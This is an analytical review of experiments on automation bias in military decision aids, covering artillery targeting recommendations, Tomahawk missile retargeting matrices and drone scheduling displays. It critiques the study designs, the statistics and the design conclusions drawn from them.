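### How well the design supports the result

Eighteen people is a small sample for a design with eight combinations of four aids and two levels of reliability. Separate groups would have had two or three people each, so the same people must have worked under more than one condition. This is efficient because it compares people with themselves, but experience with one aid can affect how they treat the next. Someone who has just used an aid that is wrong 40 percent of the time may start out suspicious of a more reliable one.

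The sample is large enough to show a drop of 19 points, but it is less suited to showing that the three decision aids were equally harmful. Suppose each person had ten wrong-advice trials with each aid, making 180 trials per aid. If accuracy is about 70 percent and the trials are independent, the difference between two aids has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. If accuracy were five points lower with a single recommendation than with a ranked list, the experiment would probably not detect it. The finding that all three aids lowered accuracy when their advice was wrong is therefore much firmer than any conclusion that the choice among them doesn't matter.

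A more serious question is whether the wrong trials were equally misleading for each aid. On the invented map, the single recommendation could be wrong in several ways, some much harder to catch than others. If the aid showed E3-A6, an operator could see at a glance that E3 is the enemy farthest from headquarters. If it showed E2-A5, which the rules count as equally wrong, the operator would have to notice that A3 is just as close to the launcher and then compare how far A3 and A5 are from headquarters.

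Errors in the information list vary even more in their effect. Changing the distance between E3 and A6 from 15 km to 18 km would make no difference, because nobody who follows the rules would choose that line. Changing the distance between E2 and A3 from 12 km to 13 km would lead a careful person to choose A5. Many numbers in the list do not affect the answer, whereas a wrong single recommendation always names a wrong pairing. Unless the experimenters put errors only in numbers that decide the answer, the comparison is biased in favour of the information aid. The worse performance at 60 percent reliability shows that at least some errors in the list misled people or slowed them down, but not that they were as damaging as the errors in the recommendations.

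The ranked list and the top three can also be wrong in more than one way. If E2-A3 and E2-A5 are swapped, the correct pairing is in second place, where a person who reads past the top line can still find it. If E2-A3 is missing from the top three, the person has to reject the whole list and go back to the map. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested that people with decision aids may stop looking for options that aren't on the screen. If so, the missing pairing should do more harm than the swapped one. Averaging over both kinds of error would hide any such difference, and could make a shortlist look better or worse than a single recommendation depending on how often each kind occurred.

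The time limit may also have counted against the decision aids. In the 2012 version, the trial ended after ten seconds whether or not the person had chosen, and only a correct choice counted as accurate. Under that rule, an operator who doubts a wrong recommendation and runs out of time checking it gets the same score as one who accepts it without looking. In a real command post the difference could be large, because only the second operator would fire at the wrong target, although a late decision can also be harmful if the launcher gets away.

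Speed gives some evidence about which of these was happening. In 2003 the same three researchers had people do the battlefield task for either 10 or 30 minutes. In both sessions, wrong advice lowered accuracy more with decision automation than with information automation. In the longer session, it also slowed people down more with decision automation. People who accept advice without checking it should be as fast when it is wrong as when it is right, so the delay suggests that many participants noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it. Participants also reported more stress in the longer sessions with automation. These results make it less likely that wrong recommendations do harm only because short sessions give people little time to get to know an aid.

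The aids were scripted, and the map always contained what a person needed to find the error, so the experiment tests only whether people check an aid's work. A real targeting aid would also tend to fail in particular situations, such as when a sensor is faulty or units are arranged unusually, and an experienced operator might learn to recognise them. Participants could not learn such patterns in the experiment, because the errors were scattered among the trials. On the other hand, the simulation's rules gave every map one correct answer. When commanders disagree about which target matters most, they have no such standard, so a wrong recommendation would be harder to recognise, even afterwards.

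### What follows for the choice of aid

Rovira and colleagues advised designers to give people information automation, or some other tool for inspecting and analysing the raw data, if a decision aid cannot be perfectly reliable. This advice fits the results at 80 percent reliability, subject to the reservation about how misleading the errors in the list were.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo drew a somewhat different conclusion from the same experiment. They took it to support their advice to keep decision automation moderate in high-risk settings. But all three decision aids left the final choice to the operator, and accuracy still fell when the advice was wrong. If "moderate" only means that a person makes the final choice, the experiment is evidence that moderate decision automation does not prevent this loss of accuracy. "Moderate" could also mean that people must work through the options,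 but the experiment did not test this because none of the three aids required it.

The explanation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offered has a similar difficulty. They argued that an information aid keeps the raw data in view and leaves people to judge the value of each option, while a decision aid makes that judgment for them. The first part of the argument cannot fully explain the result, because the terrain map was on the display for anyone to look at. The second part fits the ranked list better, since its order is a judgment about which option is best. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people stopped looking at the map or looked and deferred to the aid anyway. In the 2012 version, participants could click a button to see the distances behind a recommendation, so the researchers had a record of who had checked.

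## The same task with one recommendation and a way to check it

In 2012, Parasuraman and colleagues gave the engagement task to 100 people aged 18 to 28, more than five times as many as in the 2007 experiment. The researchers kept only one of the four aids, the single recommendation, and added an "Information" button that showed the distances it was based on. Participants had ten seconds to follow the recommended pairing or enter their own. The screen no longer had a communications window, so participants could give the map their full attention.

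Everyone went through the conditions in the same order. They started with 20 practice trials, and anyone who scored below 70 percent did 20 more. Everyone then did 50 trials unaided, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was right on 160 and wrong on 40. Before the aided trials, the researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

The researchers picked two groups of 50 from 795 genotyped people, one with low and one with high activity of an enzyme that affects brain chemistry. The low-activity group coped better with wrong advice, but the researchers wanted larger samples before drawing firm conclusions.

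| Share of correct decisions | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right on 80% of trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Same aid, correct advice only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Same aid, wrong advice only | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The imperfect aid raised average accuracy by 6.0 points in one group and 5.1 in the other, and people also decided faster with it. People using the aid did better than people alone, and better than the 80 percent they would have scored by following every recommendation. This result is unusual. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research covering 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

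The aid's errors still misled people. In the high-enzyme group, accuracy was 15 points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Parasuraman and colleagues treated this drop as the sign of automation bias, but accuracy with wrong advice was only 7 points below the group's own unaided score. In the low-enzyme group, accuracy was 4 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but nearly 3 points higher than without the aid. A wrong recommendation can help a little, for instance if it includes the right enemy but the wrong artillery unit. The gain may also mean that people had got better at the task since their unaided trials.

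Even when the imperfect aid's advice was correct, people scored about three points lower than they had with the perfect aid, or about five extra failures per person over 160 trials. Wrong advice added only about three failures per person in the high-enzyme group, compared with its unaided score. People who had caught the aid making mistakes may have started to overrule good advice or run out of time while thinking about it, though fatigue could also explain some of the loss.

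### What the button recorded

With the perfect aid, people almost never clicked the button. With the imperfect aid, both groups still rarely clicked the button when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the low-enzyme group clicked it more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group. Decisions also took longer on those trials. People who trusted the aid less checked it more (correlation −0.64).

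Nobody could know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so if people checked the wrong ones more often, something on the map must have made them suspicious before they clicked. Button clicks therefore recorded when people took a second look, but not when they checked the map by eye and were satisfied.

The trials with the perfect aid support this reading. Copying every recommendation would have given a score of 100 percent, but people scored about 94 percent while rarely clicking the button. On the remaining trials, they must have entered a different pairing or run out of time. Some of those failures were probably slips, but others may have happened because people trusted their own reading of the map over the recommendation. A low click rate is therefore weak evidence that people accepted the recommendations blindly.

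The button was also only a partial check. It showed the distances between the recommended enemy, the recommended friendly unit and headquarters, but not the distances for any other unit. On the invented map used for the 2007 experiment, this would be enough to reject E2-A6, because the window would show 23 km, which is out of range. But if the aid wrongly recommended E2-A5, the window would show 12 km between the two units and 14 km from A5 to headquarters, which both look fine, and it would not show the better choice, A3. A careful person could click, see nothing wrong and accept the error with more confidence than before. How often this happened depends on which wrong pairings the researchers put into the trials.

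### When an imperfect aid is worth having

The separate scores for right and wrong advice give a break-even reliability for this task. M, C and W again stand for accuracy unaided, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Average accuracy with an aid of reliability r is rC + (1 − r)W, which, as long as C is above W, exceeds M when

r > (M − W) / (C − W).

For the high-enzyme group this is

(82.5 − 75.4) / (90.6 − 75.4) = 7.1 / 15.2 = 0.47,

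so an aid that was right slightly less than half the time would already have raised average accuracy. For the low-enzyme group the numerator is negative, which would mean that even an aid that was always wrong is better than none.

That second result is absurd, and it shows how much the formula depends on its inputs. M came from people who were still fairly new to the task. W came from people whose aid was usually right, but people whose aid was always wrong would soon ignore it. The 2007 results also suggest that W falls as an aid becomes more reliable. C varies too, and was about three points higher with the perfect aid.

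The break-even point also varies widely between tasks, which is a reason to be careful with general thresholds. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, it was between 73 and 83 percent, depending on how they counted flights. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, used an aid with 75 percent reliability and noted that people are more likely to rely on an aid above 70 percent. But people can rely on an aid that makes their decisions worse.

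The calculation so far counts every wrong engagement as equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine for detecting failures by considering both how likely each kind of error is and how bad its consequences are. The same approach can reverse the conclusion about a targeting aid.

Suppose the aid gives wrong advice mainly when friendly troops are close to the target, so a wrong engagement on those trials does ten times as much harm as on others. Suppose also that unaided people are equally accurate in both situations. With the high-enzyme group's scores, 100 decisions would turn out as follows.

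| | Errors in 80 ordinary situations | Errors in 20 dangerous situations | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 49.00 |
| Imperfect aid | 7.52 | 4.92 | 12.44 | 56.72 |

The aid prevents about five errors in every 100 decisions, yet the total cost goes up by 16 percent. The verdict changes once an error in a dangerous situation costs more than about 4.6 times as much as an ordinary one. To find the reliability needed at a cost ratio of k, multiply the harm from wrong advice by k:

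r > k(M − W) / [(C − M) + k(M − W)].

With k = 10, the aid has to be right 90 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. With k = 100, it has to be right 99 percent of the time.

These calculations assume that people behave the same way however serious an error would be, but some evidence suggests they take more care when more is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people in which access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when there were no stakes and by about 11 when there were. If higher stakes had the same effect on the targeting task, W would rise somewhat and the aid would remain worthwhile at a somewhat higher cost ratio.

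### What the fixed order may hide

Because everyone did the unaided trials first, practice could account for some or all of the aid's apparent benefit. Participants had made at least 120 decisions before they first used the imperfect aid, and at least 320 by the end. If their unaided accuracy had risen by five or six points in that time, the aid added nothing on average. An improvement of that size is quite possible, since participants in the 2007 experiment scored 89 percent unaided, about what these groups scored with the imperfect aid.

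The rough model of blind following used for the 2007 results does not fit here. If people's usual accuracy was 82.5 percent, the high-enzyme group's score on correct advice implies that they accepted it without checking it 46 percent of the time, while their score on wrong advice implies only 9 percent. These rates should be equal, because people who haven't checked the advice can't accept it more often when it is right.

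Correct advice may also help people who check it, or people may have improved. If their unaided accuracy had risen to 88.9 percent, accepting the advice without checking it on 15 percent of trials would produce both scores almost exactly. The imperfect aid would then have lowered average accuracy from 88.9 to 87.6 percent. Even with 100 people, the experiment can't show which explanation is right, because everyone did the conditions in the same order.

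People can keep learning a task while an aid helps them with it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students handle faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and tested them without an aid before and after some of them had used one. Students who had used the aid's diagnoses improved at diagnosing faults themselves about as much as students who had worked unaided throughout.

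A second unaided block at the end of the targeting experiment would have shown how much people had improved. Varying the order of the conditions would also have helped. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, did this when comparing AI advice that was always on screen with advice that people had to ask for. They ran two versions of the experiment to balance the order of the conditions and ensure that each pair of faces appeared in both.

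The fixed order also gave everyone 50 correct recommendations in a row before the first wrong one. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that the length of such a run matters less for complacency than whether people have ever seen the aid fail. They had 88 students use an aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half had also seen it make a wrong diagnosis at the start. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, but 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

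This suggests that the 2012 scores on wrong advice may overstate how well people handle an aid's first error, which may be the only one that matters if the aid fails once a year. Each participant met 40 errors, so the average mostly reflects choices made after people had a chance to learn that the aid could fail. Suppose that only 40 percent of people chose correctly on the first error and 82 percent on each of the other 39. The average would be 81 percent, which is what the two groups scored together, and it would not show the poor result on the first error.

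### The missing comparison with an information aid

Nobody in the 2012 experiment saw a list of distances without a recommendation, or a recommendation without the button, so the results cannot show whether information alone would have worked as well or whether the button helped. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 81 percent across the two groups, compared with 70 percent in 2007. The button may have contributed to this difference, but the 2012 participants also had no second task to distract them, and their aid's errors may have been easier to spot.

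*Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes a design that would separate the effect of a recommendation from that of information. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions in two blocks of 60 trials, one with recommendations and one without. Some participants also had additional information, which was not always accurate. An equivalent version of the engagement task would give people the distances for every eligible pairing, with and without a recommended choice, and some of those distances would be wrong.

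Rovira and colleagues had advised designers to replace imperfect decision aids with information aids, so it matters how the two compare when both are imperfect. The 2012 experiment compares an imperfect recommendation only with no help at all. People averaged 89 percent with the recommendation and 83 percent without it, but if they could reach 93 percent with an equally fallible list of distances, the list would be the better aid.

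## Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain came closer to comparing information with a recommendation. All participants chose missiles from a table of information, and on one of two trials the table also ranked the candidate missiles. The manuscript is undated but describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as recent. The US Navy funded the work because it would soon need people for a job nobody had done before.

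Unlike earlier Tomahawks, the new Tactical Tomahawk could change targets in flight. The navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. It also wanted some of them to circle until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that can be located only when it starts transmitting. The operator then has to choose a missile with enough fuel, a suitable warhead and enough time to reach the target, and should not normally divert one from a more important target.

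Designers usually start by watching people who do the job well. Cummings and Guerlain (2003) started with a map of the retargeting decision instead. As they pointed out in *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, the Tomahawk then in service was a "fire-and-forget" missile, so there were no operators to watch and no control system to study.

### The decision ladder

The map was a decision ladder, a kind of diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It sets out the steps between an alert and an action, along with what someone knows after each step. The steps are the same whether a person or a computer carries them out. For retargeting, they are roughly these:

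1. Learn that a target has appeared and identify it.
2. Observe where the missiles and targets are and which missile is going where.
3. Find the candidates, meaning the missiles that could hit the new target.
4. Predict what diverting each candidate would do to the rest of the strike.
5. Weigh the options against the goals of the strike, going back to the predictions as often as necessary.
6. Settle on a missile.
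7. Work out the commands and send them.

Operators do not always go through every step. If a commander orders the use of a particular missile, the operator can go almost directly from identifying the target to sending the commands. Cummings and Guerlain proposed treating automation as the same kind of shortcut. When a computer names a missile, the operator can skip searching, predicting and weighing, and the ladder shows what the operator has not learned by skipping them.

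They thought a computer should find the candidate missiles. The search follows fixed rules about fuel, warheads and so on, and doing it by hand for 128 missiles would overwhelm anyone. They put it at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, which here means only that the computer picks out the candidates without asking and then shows them to the operator. They thought the operator would lose no knowledge needed later, but that holds only if the data are right. If an incorrect fuel reading makes a usable missile look short of fuel, the computer will leave it out, and the operator will have no reason to look at it again. The experiment did not include errors of this kind, so it can't show how safe it is to automate the search.

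They were much less sure about automating the choice among the candidates, because "best" is ambiguous and may depend on facts that the algorithm lacks. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, or a missile's communications might be failing. They ruled out level 6, at which the computer acts unless someone vetoes it in time, and all higher levels. They also worried that even a shortlist of the three best missiles could lead an operator to skip important steps, and that an operator asked only for approval at the end would have little basis for refusing.

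### The experiment on paper

To find out whether a recommendation would help, Cummings and Guerlain printed a decision matrix on paper. Each row was a missile and each column a target, with the new target's column highlighted in red. Shaded cells showed where each missile was already going. A time in parentheses meant the missile could still switch to that target and showed how long the operator had to decide. An empty cell meant the missile could not switch to that target.

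One version of the matrix also had a circle beside each candidate missile for the new target. The circle was black for the best fit and white for a poor fit. An algorithm set the color based on the time to impact, the priorities already given to the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling.

The small matrix below uses invented missiles and times. The new target is an anti-aircraft launcher.

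| | New launcher | Bridge (high priority) | Depot (medium) | Runway (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ○ (10:00) | Assigned | | |
| M2 | ◐ (6:00) | | | Assigned |
| M3 | | | Assigned | |
| M4, circling | ● (9:00) | | | (8:00) |

M3 has the wrong warhead for the launcher, so its cell is empty. Sending M1 would leave the bridge unhit, and sending M2 would leave the runway unhit. M4 has no target to give up, so it is the best choice if there is nothing else to consider.

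Suppose an intelligence report says that a second launcher will probably appear in 20 minutes. Only M4 can wait for it, so M2 should attack the first launcher. That leaves no missile for the runway. M4 could replace M2 there, but only if the operator decides within eight minutes, and the second launcher would then have no missile assigned to it. Each choice changes the value of the others, which is why the ladder shows the operator going back and forth at this point. The black circle stays beside M4 because the algorithm has no data on the second launcher, just as the aid in the earlier artillery example had no data on ammunition.

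The participants were 64 University of Virginia undergraduates taking a course on human-machine interfaces. Seventy began, but six did badly on a quiz about the symbols and the matrix and could not continue. Training took about an hour and a half and included six practice sessions. Each student then did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. They heard a description of the situation, saw a map projected at the front of the classroom and circled their answer on paper while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. In the trial with the circles, half the students received intelligence that made the top recommendation wrong. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the trials, so practice is less of a problem here than in the 2012 targeting experiment.

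In the version without circles, the computer had already found the candidates and worked out the deadlines. This version was therefore an information aid, although they described it as offering no assistance. The experiment compared this aid with the same aid plus a ranking, which is the comparison a designer needs before adding the ranking. The experiment had no manual baseline, because nobody had to search through unfiltered missile data.

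### Speed and accuracy

The circles made people significantly faster (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). They accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in people's times from one trial to the other, after setting aside the variation due to whether the recommendation was right. Cummings and Guerlain gave no average times, so it is hard to say how much the gain would matter in practice. In their sample matrix, the deadlines for the three candidates were six to ten minutes away. Saving half a minute would hardly matter for a single target with that much time, but it might if several appeared at once.

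People decided about as fast when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, but in the longer sensor-to-shooter sessions, wrong advice slowed people down. The students may not have noticed that the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence. Or they may have taken in the intelligence during the spoken description, before the timing began, so they didn't need to think about it later.

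Accuracy did not differ significantly between trials with circles and trials without them (p = .222). This comparison combined students who saw a correct recommendation with students who saw a wrong one, so if correct recommendations helped and wrong ones hurt, the two effects would partly cancel. A sample of 64 people is also too small to rule out a modest effect of the circles.

With the circles, students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the ranking could cause automation bias and that designers should change it or leave it out. They acknowledged that the test did not establish cause and effect.

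More basically, the p value is doubtful because Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test, which compares two yes-or-no results from the same people. It ignores everyone who was right both times or wrong both times, and tests whether the rest split evenly between changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right. That suits the comparison of trials with and without circles, because everyone did both. But each student saw only one recommendation, either right or wrong. The 62 in the timing result fits this, since it equals 64 people minus two groups. Two separate groups provide no pairs to compare, so the usual choice would be a chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test.

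Cummings and Guerlain do not say in the manuscript what they paired. They explain that they chose the test because the independent and dependent variables each had two possible values. This could mean that they paired whether the recommendation was correct with whether the answer was correct, which would make the test misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 32 students saw a correct recommendation and 32 a wrong one, and 30 in each group answered correctly. Whether the recommendation was correct then made no difference. But the test would compare the 2 students who answered wrongly after a correct recommendation with the 30 who answered correctly after a wrong one, and would give a p value far below .001 even though there was no effect. If Cummings and Guerlain paired variables in this way throughout, the result of .222 is unreliable too.

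The direction of the difference is clearer than its strength. If 28 of 32 people in one group answered correctly and 20 of 32 in the other, a chi-squared test would give p = .02 and Fisher's exact test would give p = .04. An experiment of this size could therefore detect only a large effect, around 25 percentage points, reliably enough to guide a design.

Even a valid test would not show whether the circles caused the errors. The manuscript mentions the intelligence only for the trials with circles. A situation with an intelligence report is harder whatever the matrix shows, because people have to remember the report and work out which missile it affects. If students without circles would also have got 20 out of 32 right in that situation, the ranking did no harm. To find out, an experimenter would give everyone the report but show the circles to only some of them. The 2007 targeting experiment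 did have an unaided score for comparison.

How to interpret the students' choices also depends on what they thought the circles meant. A student who believed that the algorithm had already accounted for the intelligence report had a good reason to follow it. Cummings and Guerlain don't say whether they told the students that the algorithm had not, so it is unclear whether students who followed it ignored the report or considered it and assumed that the computer had more information. The quiz makes it less likely that students simply misread the matrix.

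Testing each person on only two trials is a weakness because a confusing sentence in one of the descriptions could affect the whole result. The advantage is that nobody could learn from a series of errors during the test, so the answers, unlike the averages from the 2012 experiment, reflect how people treat the first wrong recommendation they meet.

### Differing descriptions of the aid

Cummings also reported the finding in a 2004 conference paper. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan cited that paper in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* and wrote that the aid had recommended a single course of action. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, later brought the experiment into the debate on such weapons in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

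| Account | What the aid gave | Level of automation | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | Three ranked candidates | 2 with circles, 1 without | 64 students |
| Cummings and colleagues | A single course of action | Not stated | Not stated |
| ICRAC | "Computer recommendations" | "Level 3", on a different scale | "Operators" |

The first two descriptions are compatible if the black circle is treated as the recommendation and the other circles as background, but they suggest different things to a designer. A student who rejected the black circle could still see two other candidates, and the right one might have had the next-darkest circle. A single recommendation would not provide that help.

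The level numbers are also unclear. Cummings and Guerlain classed the ranked matrix as level 2. They had earlier classed a recommendation of the three best missiles as level 4, although level 4 on the ten-level scale means a single suggestion. ICRAC cited the experiment as evidence that its own Level 3 is unacceptable, but the students' matrix is more like the ranked lists that ICRAC discusses separately. Calling the students "operators" also makes the evidence sound closer to military practice than it was.

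### Showing the candidates without a ranking

Cummings and Guerlain left the circles out of their next prototype. The computer would still find the candidates and show the deadlines, but the operator would choose without a ranking. They called this a conservative approach for a new weapon interface and planned to reconsider it after seeing how people used the prototype.

The experiment gives this decision only modest support. Half of the recommendations were wrong, presumably far more than the navy would accept, yet average accuracy was not significantly lower with the circles. A more reliable ranking would have had more chances to help. The ladder provides a stronger argument, because the ranking would tend to fail when the operator knew something that the algorithm did not take into account, which is when the operator's own judgment mattered most. A mistake could also waste a missile worth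 about a million dollars or have much worse consequences.

Cummings (2006) suggested in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. An operator who follows a recommendation may feel that the computer made the decision. Commanders might then redirect missiles without the deliberation that went into older strikes, which took months to plan. This argument does not depend on how often the computer is right.

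This is a reason for caution, but nobody had tested it on missile retargeting, and removing the ranking would solve only part of the problem. Even without the circles on the screen, the operator may be a thousand miles from the target. Cummings also cited an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they had to justify their performance. That suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the recommendation but require operators to explain their choice.

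Leaving out the ranking makes sense only if the matrix is useful without it. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested this with 42 University of Virginia students, who controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without the matrix, and concluded that the matrix was useful. The study compared the information aid with an interface that lacks it, which is part of the comparison missing from the paper experiment. It does not show whether a ranking would have helped further.

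It is harder to establish what the navy eventually built. *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Control* (2004) described a system meant for young sailors not long out of high school, so the students in these experiments may have been close to real operators in age, if not in training. *User-Centered Design* (Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick, 2012) described work done between 2004 and 2010 on a later version of the system's interface. Designers interviewed dozens of sailors and several trainers, and concentrated on what inexperienced operators found difficult. The article left out examples from the analysis of operators' tasks for security reasons, and it does not show whether the system ranks missiles.

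### The simulated control station

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the two screens of the later prototype, the Tactical Tomahawk interface for monitoring and retargeting. The right-hand screen had a map of the missiles, targets and terrain, and a bar comparing the missiles' launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The left-hand screen had a chat box and the decision matrix, which showed the current state of every missile that could be retargeted and its remaining options. The chat box carried routine information, reports from the missiles and messages that required a response.

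Forty-two navy personnel used the prototype in a simulation. According to Cummings and colleagues, performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Jones and Guerlain's students did not confirm this limit. If the limit is real, it strengthens the case for letting a computer find the candidates, because the navy had in mind strikes of up to 128 missiles. It may also strengthen the case for a ranking, since overloaded people have less time to weigh the options themselves.

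The designers used the chat box to ask participants questions, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed or which missile could reach a particular target soonest. Slow answers indicated a high workload, and wrong answers indicated that the person had lost track of the situation. The researchers repeatedly told participants that retargeting came first and chat was the least important task. Many people still answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent target, which the designers had not expected.

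Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Chatty people tended to have lower overall scores, which combined speed and accuracy (correlation −0.292, p = .008). She treated this finding as exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test it. The p value also looks too small for 42 people, since a correlation of that size would give a p value of about .06. A p value of .008 fits the 82 results that Cummings and colleagues plotted from the simulation, which suggests that the analysis counted nearly everyone twice, once at each pace.

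## Aids that propose whole plans and schedules

The Tomahawk retargeting matrix ranked missiles for one new target at a time. Other aids propose a schedule for several aircraft at once, or pair every missile in a strike with a mission. Such a plan is harder to check than a single pairing. If any of ten missiles could fly any of ten missions, with one missile per mission, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 possible plans. A person can check that a proposed plan breaks no rules by looking at its ten pairings, but cannot practically compare it by hand with all the others. A plan can therefore work and still be worse than one the person would have made alone. It can also go out of date, because a change to one target may upset the timing of everything after it.

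### Scheduling four armed drones

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had one person supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Cummings and Mitchell describe the same experiment more briefly in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets in half an hour. At each target, the operator had a 10-second window to arm the weapon, then a 20-second window to fire it. Operators also had to steer drones around new threats, deal with changes to the target list and answer commanders' questions in a chat box.

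An operator who expected a drone to be late, or expected to be too busy, could ask for a later deadline. The request was almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead and certain to fail if made at the last moment.

The researchers built four versions of the scheduling display.

| Version | What the operator saw | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of deadlines, arrival times and the next expected action | Kept the table up to date |
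| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline for each drone | Kept the timeline up to date |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted | Recommended delaying particular targets |
| Super-active | The timeline, with a countdown box before each arming or firing | Armed and fired unless the operator objected |

The manual and passive versions are information aids, and the active version adds a decision aid. In the super-active version, the computer carries out the action instead of recommending one, so this version is not just a stronger form of the active one. The name "manual" is also misleading, because everyone did the task with the table, which was already easier to use than the documents real operators worked from.

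Twelve people took part, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees, and only three used each version. Everyone did one session with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Mitchell and colleagues scored the sessions by targets destroyed and damage assessments completed, minus penalties for mistakes. The choice of display made no significant difference in the sessions with 7 events, but people using the active version did worst in the sessions with 13.

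Cummings and Mitchell wrote that the active version was then significantly worse than all three others. The results in the longer report are weaker, with only the gap between the active and super-active versions reaching significance (p = .032). The overall effect of the display across both sessions was not significant (p = .076). Three people used each display, so one confused operator could account for much of a group's poor score.

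The researchers' explanation still deserves weight because they had watched the sessions. They thought the highlighting drew attention to busy periods 10 or 15 minutes away, which were much less certain than those in the next five minutes. Under pressure, people treated near and distant predictions as equally likely. They tried to fix the whole schedule, kept asking for delays, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

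Each fix could also create more work. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are both due to fire at 12:10. The computer recommends delaying drone 2's target by a minute, which removes the clash. But drone 3 is due to start a 45-second damage assessment at 12:11, so the operator now has a new clash to resolve and perhaps another delay to request. People with the manual table asked for a delay only when a drone was about to miss a deadline, so they didn't get into this loop.

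In the targeting experiments, a recommendation did harm when it was wrong and the person followed it. Here, the computer could correctly recommend a delay that removed a clash, and the person could still do worse because they had worked on that clash at all. Counting only the wrong recommendations that people followed would miss this harm.

It is less clear that the recommendation caused the poor result. The active version added two things to the timeline, and one of them, the prediction of busy periods, is usually classed as information automation. Mitchell and colleagues mostly blamed the highlighting. If they were right, the worst result in the experiment came from an information aid. They also thought the result might be specific to their design, which did not show how uncertain each prediction was. In an earlier drone experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, the results favoured an aid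 that acted only with the operator's consent, the nearest equivalent to the active version.

### Firing unless the operator objects

The super-active version produced the highest scores, though not significantly higher than those from the two information displays. It also reduced the time when at least one drone was waiting for the operator. In every version, most of that waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed something.

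An automatic system of this kind is dangerous when the plan has changed and the computer carries out the old one. Mitchell and colleagues cited the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often ran in a similar mode and which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the war in Iraq, killing three people. To create situations in which the plan had changed, the researchers cancelled some targets during each session. The operator learned of each cancellation from a chat message with a sound alert. In the super-active version, the computer would still fire on a cancelled target unless the operator vetoed the shot in the countdown box or removed the target from the drone's plan.

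Each person had nominally five chances to fire on a cancelled target, about 60 for the whole group. The group made this error eight times, seven of them in the sessions with 13 events. Cummings and Mitchell reported evidence of automation bias, because people using the super-active version made more of these errors than those using the passive or active version. They suggested that operators were content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders.

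However, the manual group, in which the computer never fired anything, made the most errors. The differences among the four groups were also far from significant (p = .878). If, for example, the worst group erred on 3 of its 15 chances and the best on 1 of 15, an experiment would need roughly 100 chances per group to detect that difference reliably.

The three people in the super-active group correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, which also counts against simple complacency. In eight of those cases, they removed the target from the plan, which took more steps than pressing the veto box. If all 13 cases involved cancelled targets, they stopped most of the mistakes the computer was about to make.

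Cummings and Mitchell found the errors more revealing because this group seemed the most aware of the situation. Their measure of awareness is doubtful, though. They wrote that it came from people's answers to the chat questions, but Mitchell and colleagues reported the same p values for observers' ratings, and wrote that they had dropped the answers because the two measures disagreed. The ratings depended partly on how long drones lingered at targets they had missed, so a computer that fires on time will improve them whether or not the operator is paying attention.

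The scoring also favoured automatic firing. A person lost 45 points for destroying a cancelled target, the value of an average target, so hitting one cancelled target and one extra legitimate one broke even. Few commanders would accept that exchange. Cummings and Mitchell warned that a veto system might not be acceptable for releasing weapons, even if it performed better overall, and thought it more suitable for reconnaissance.

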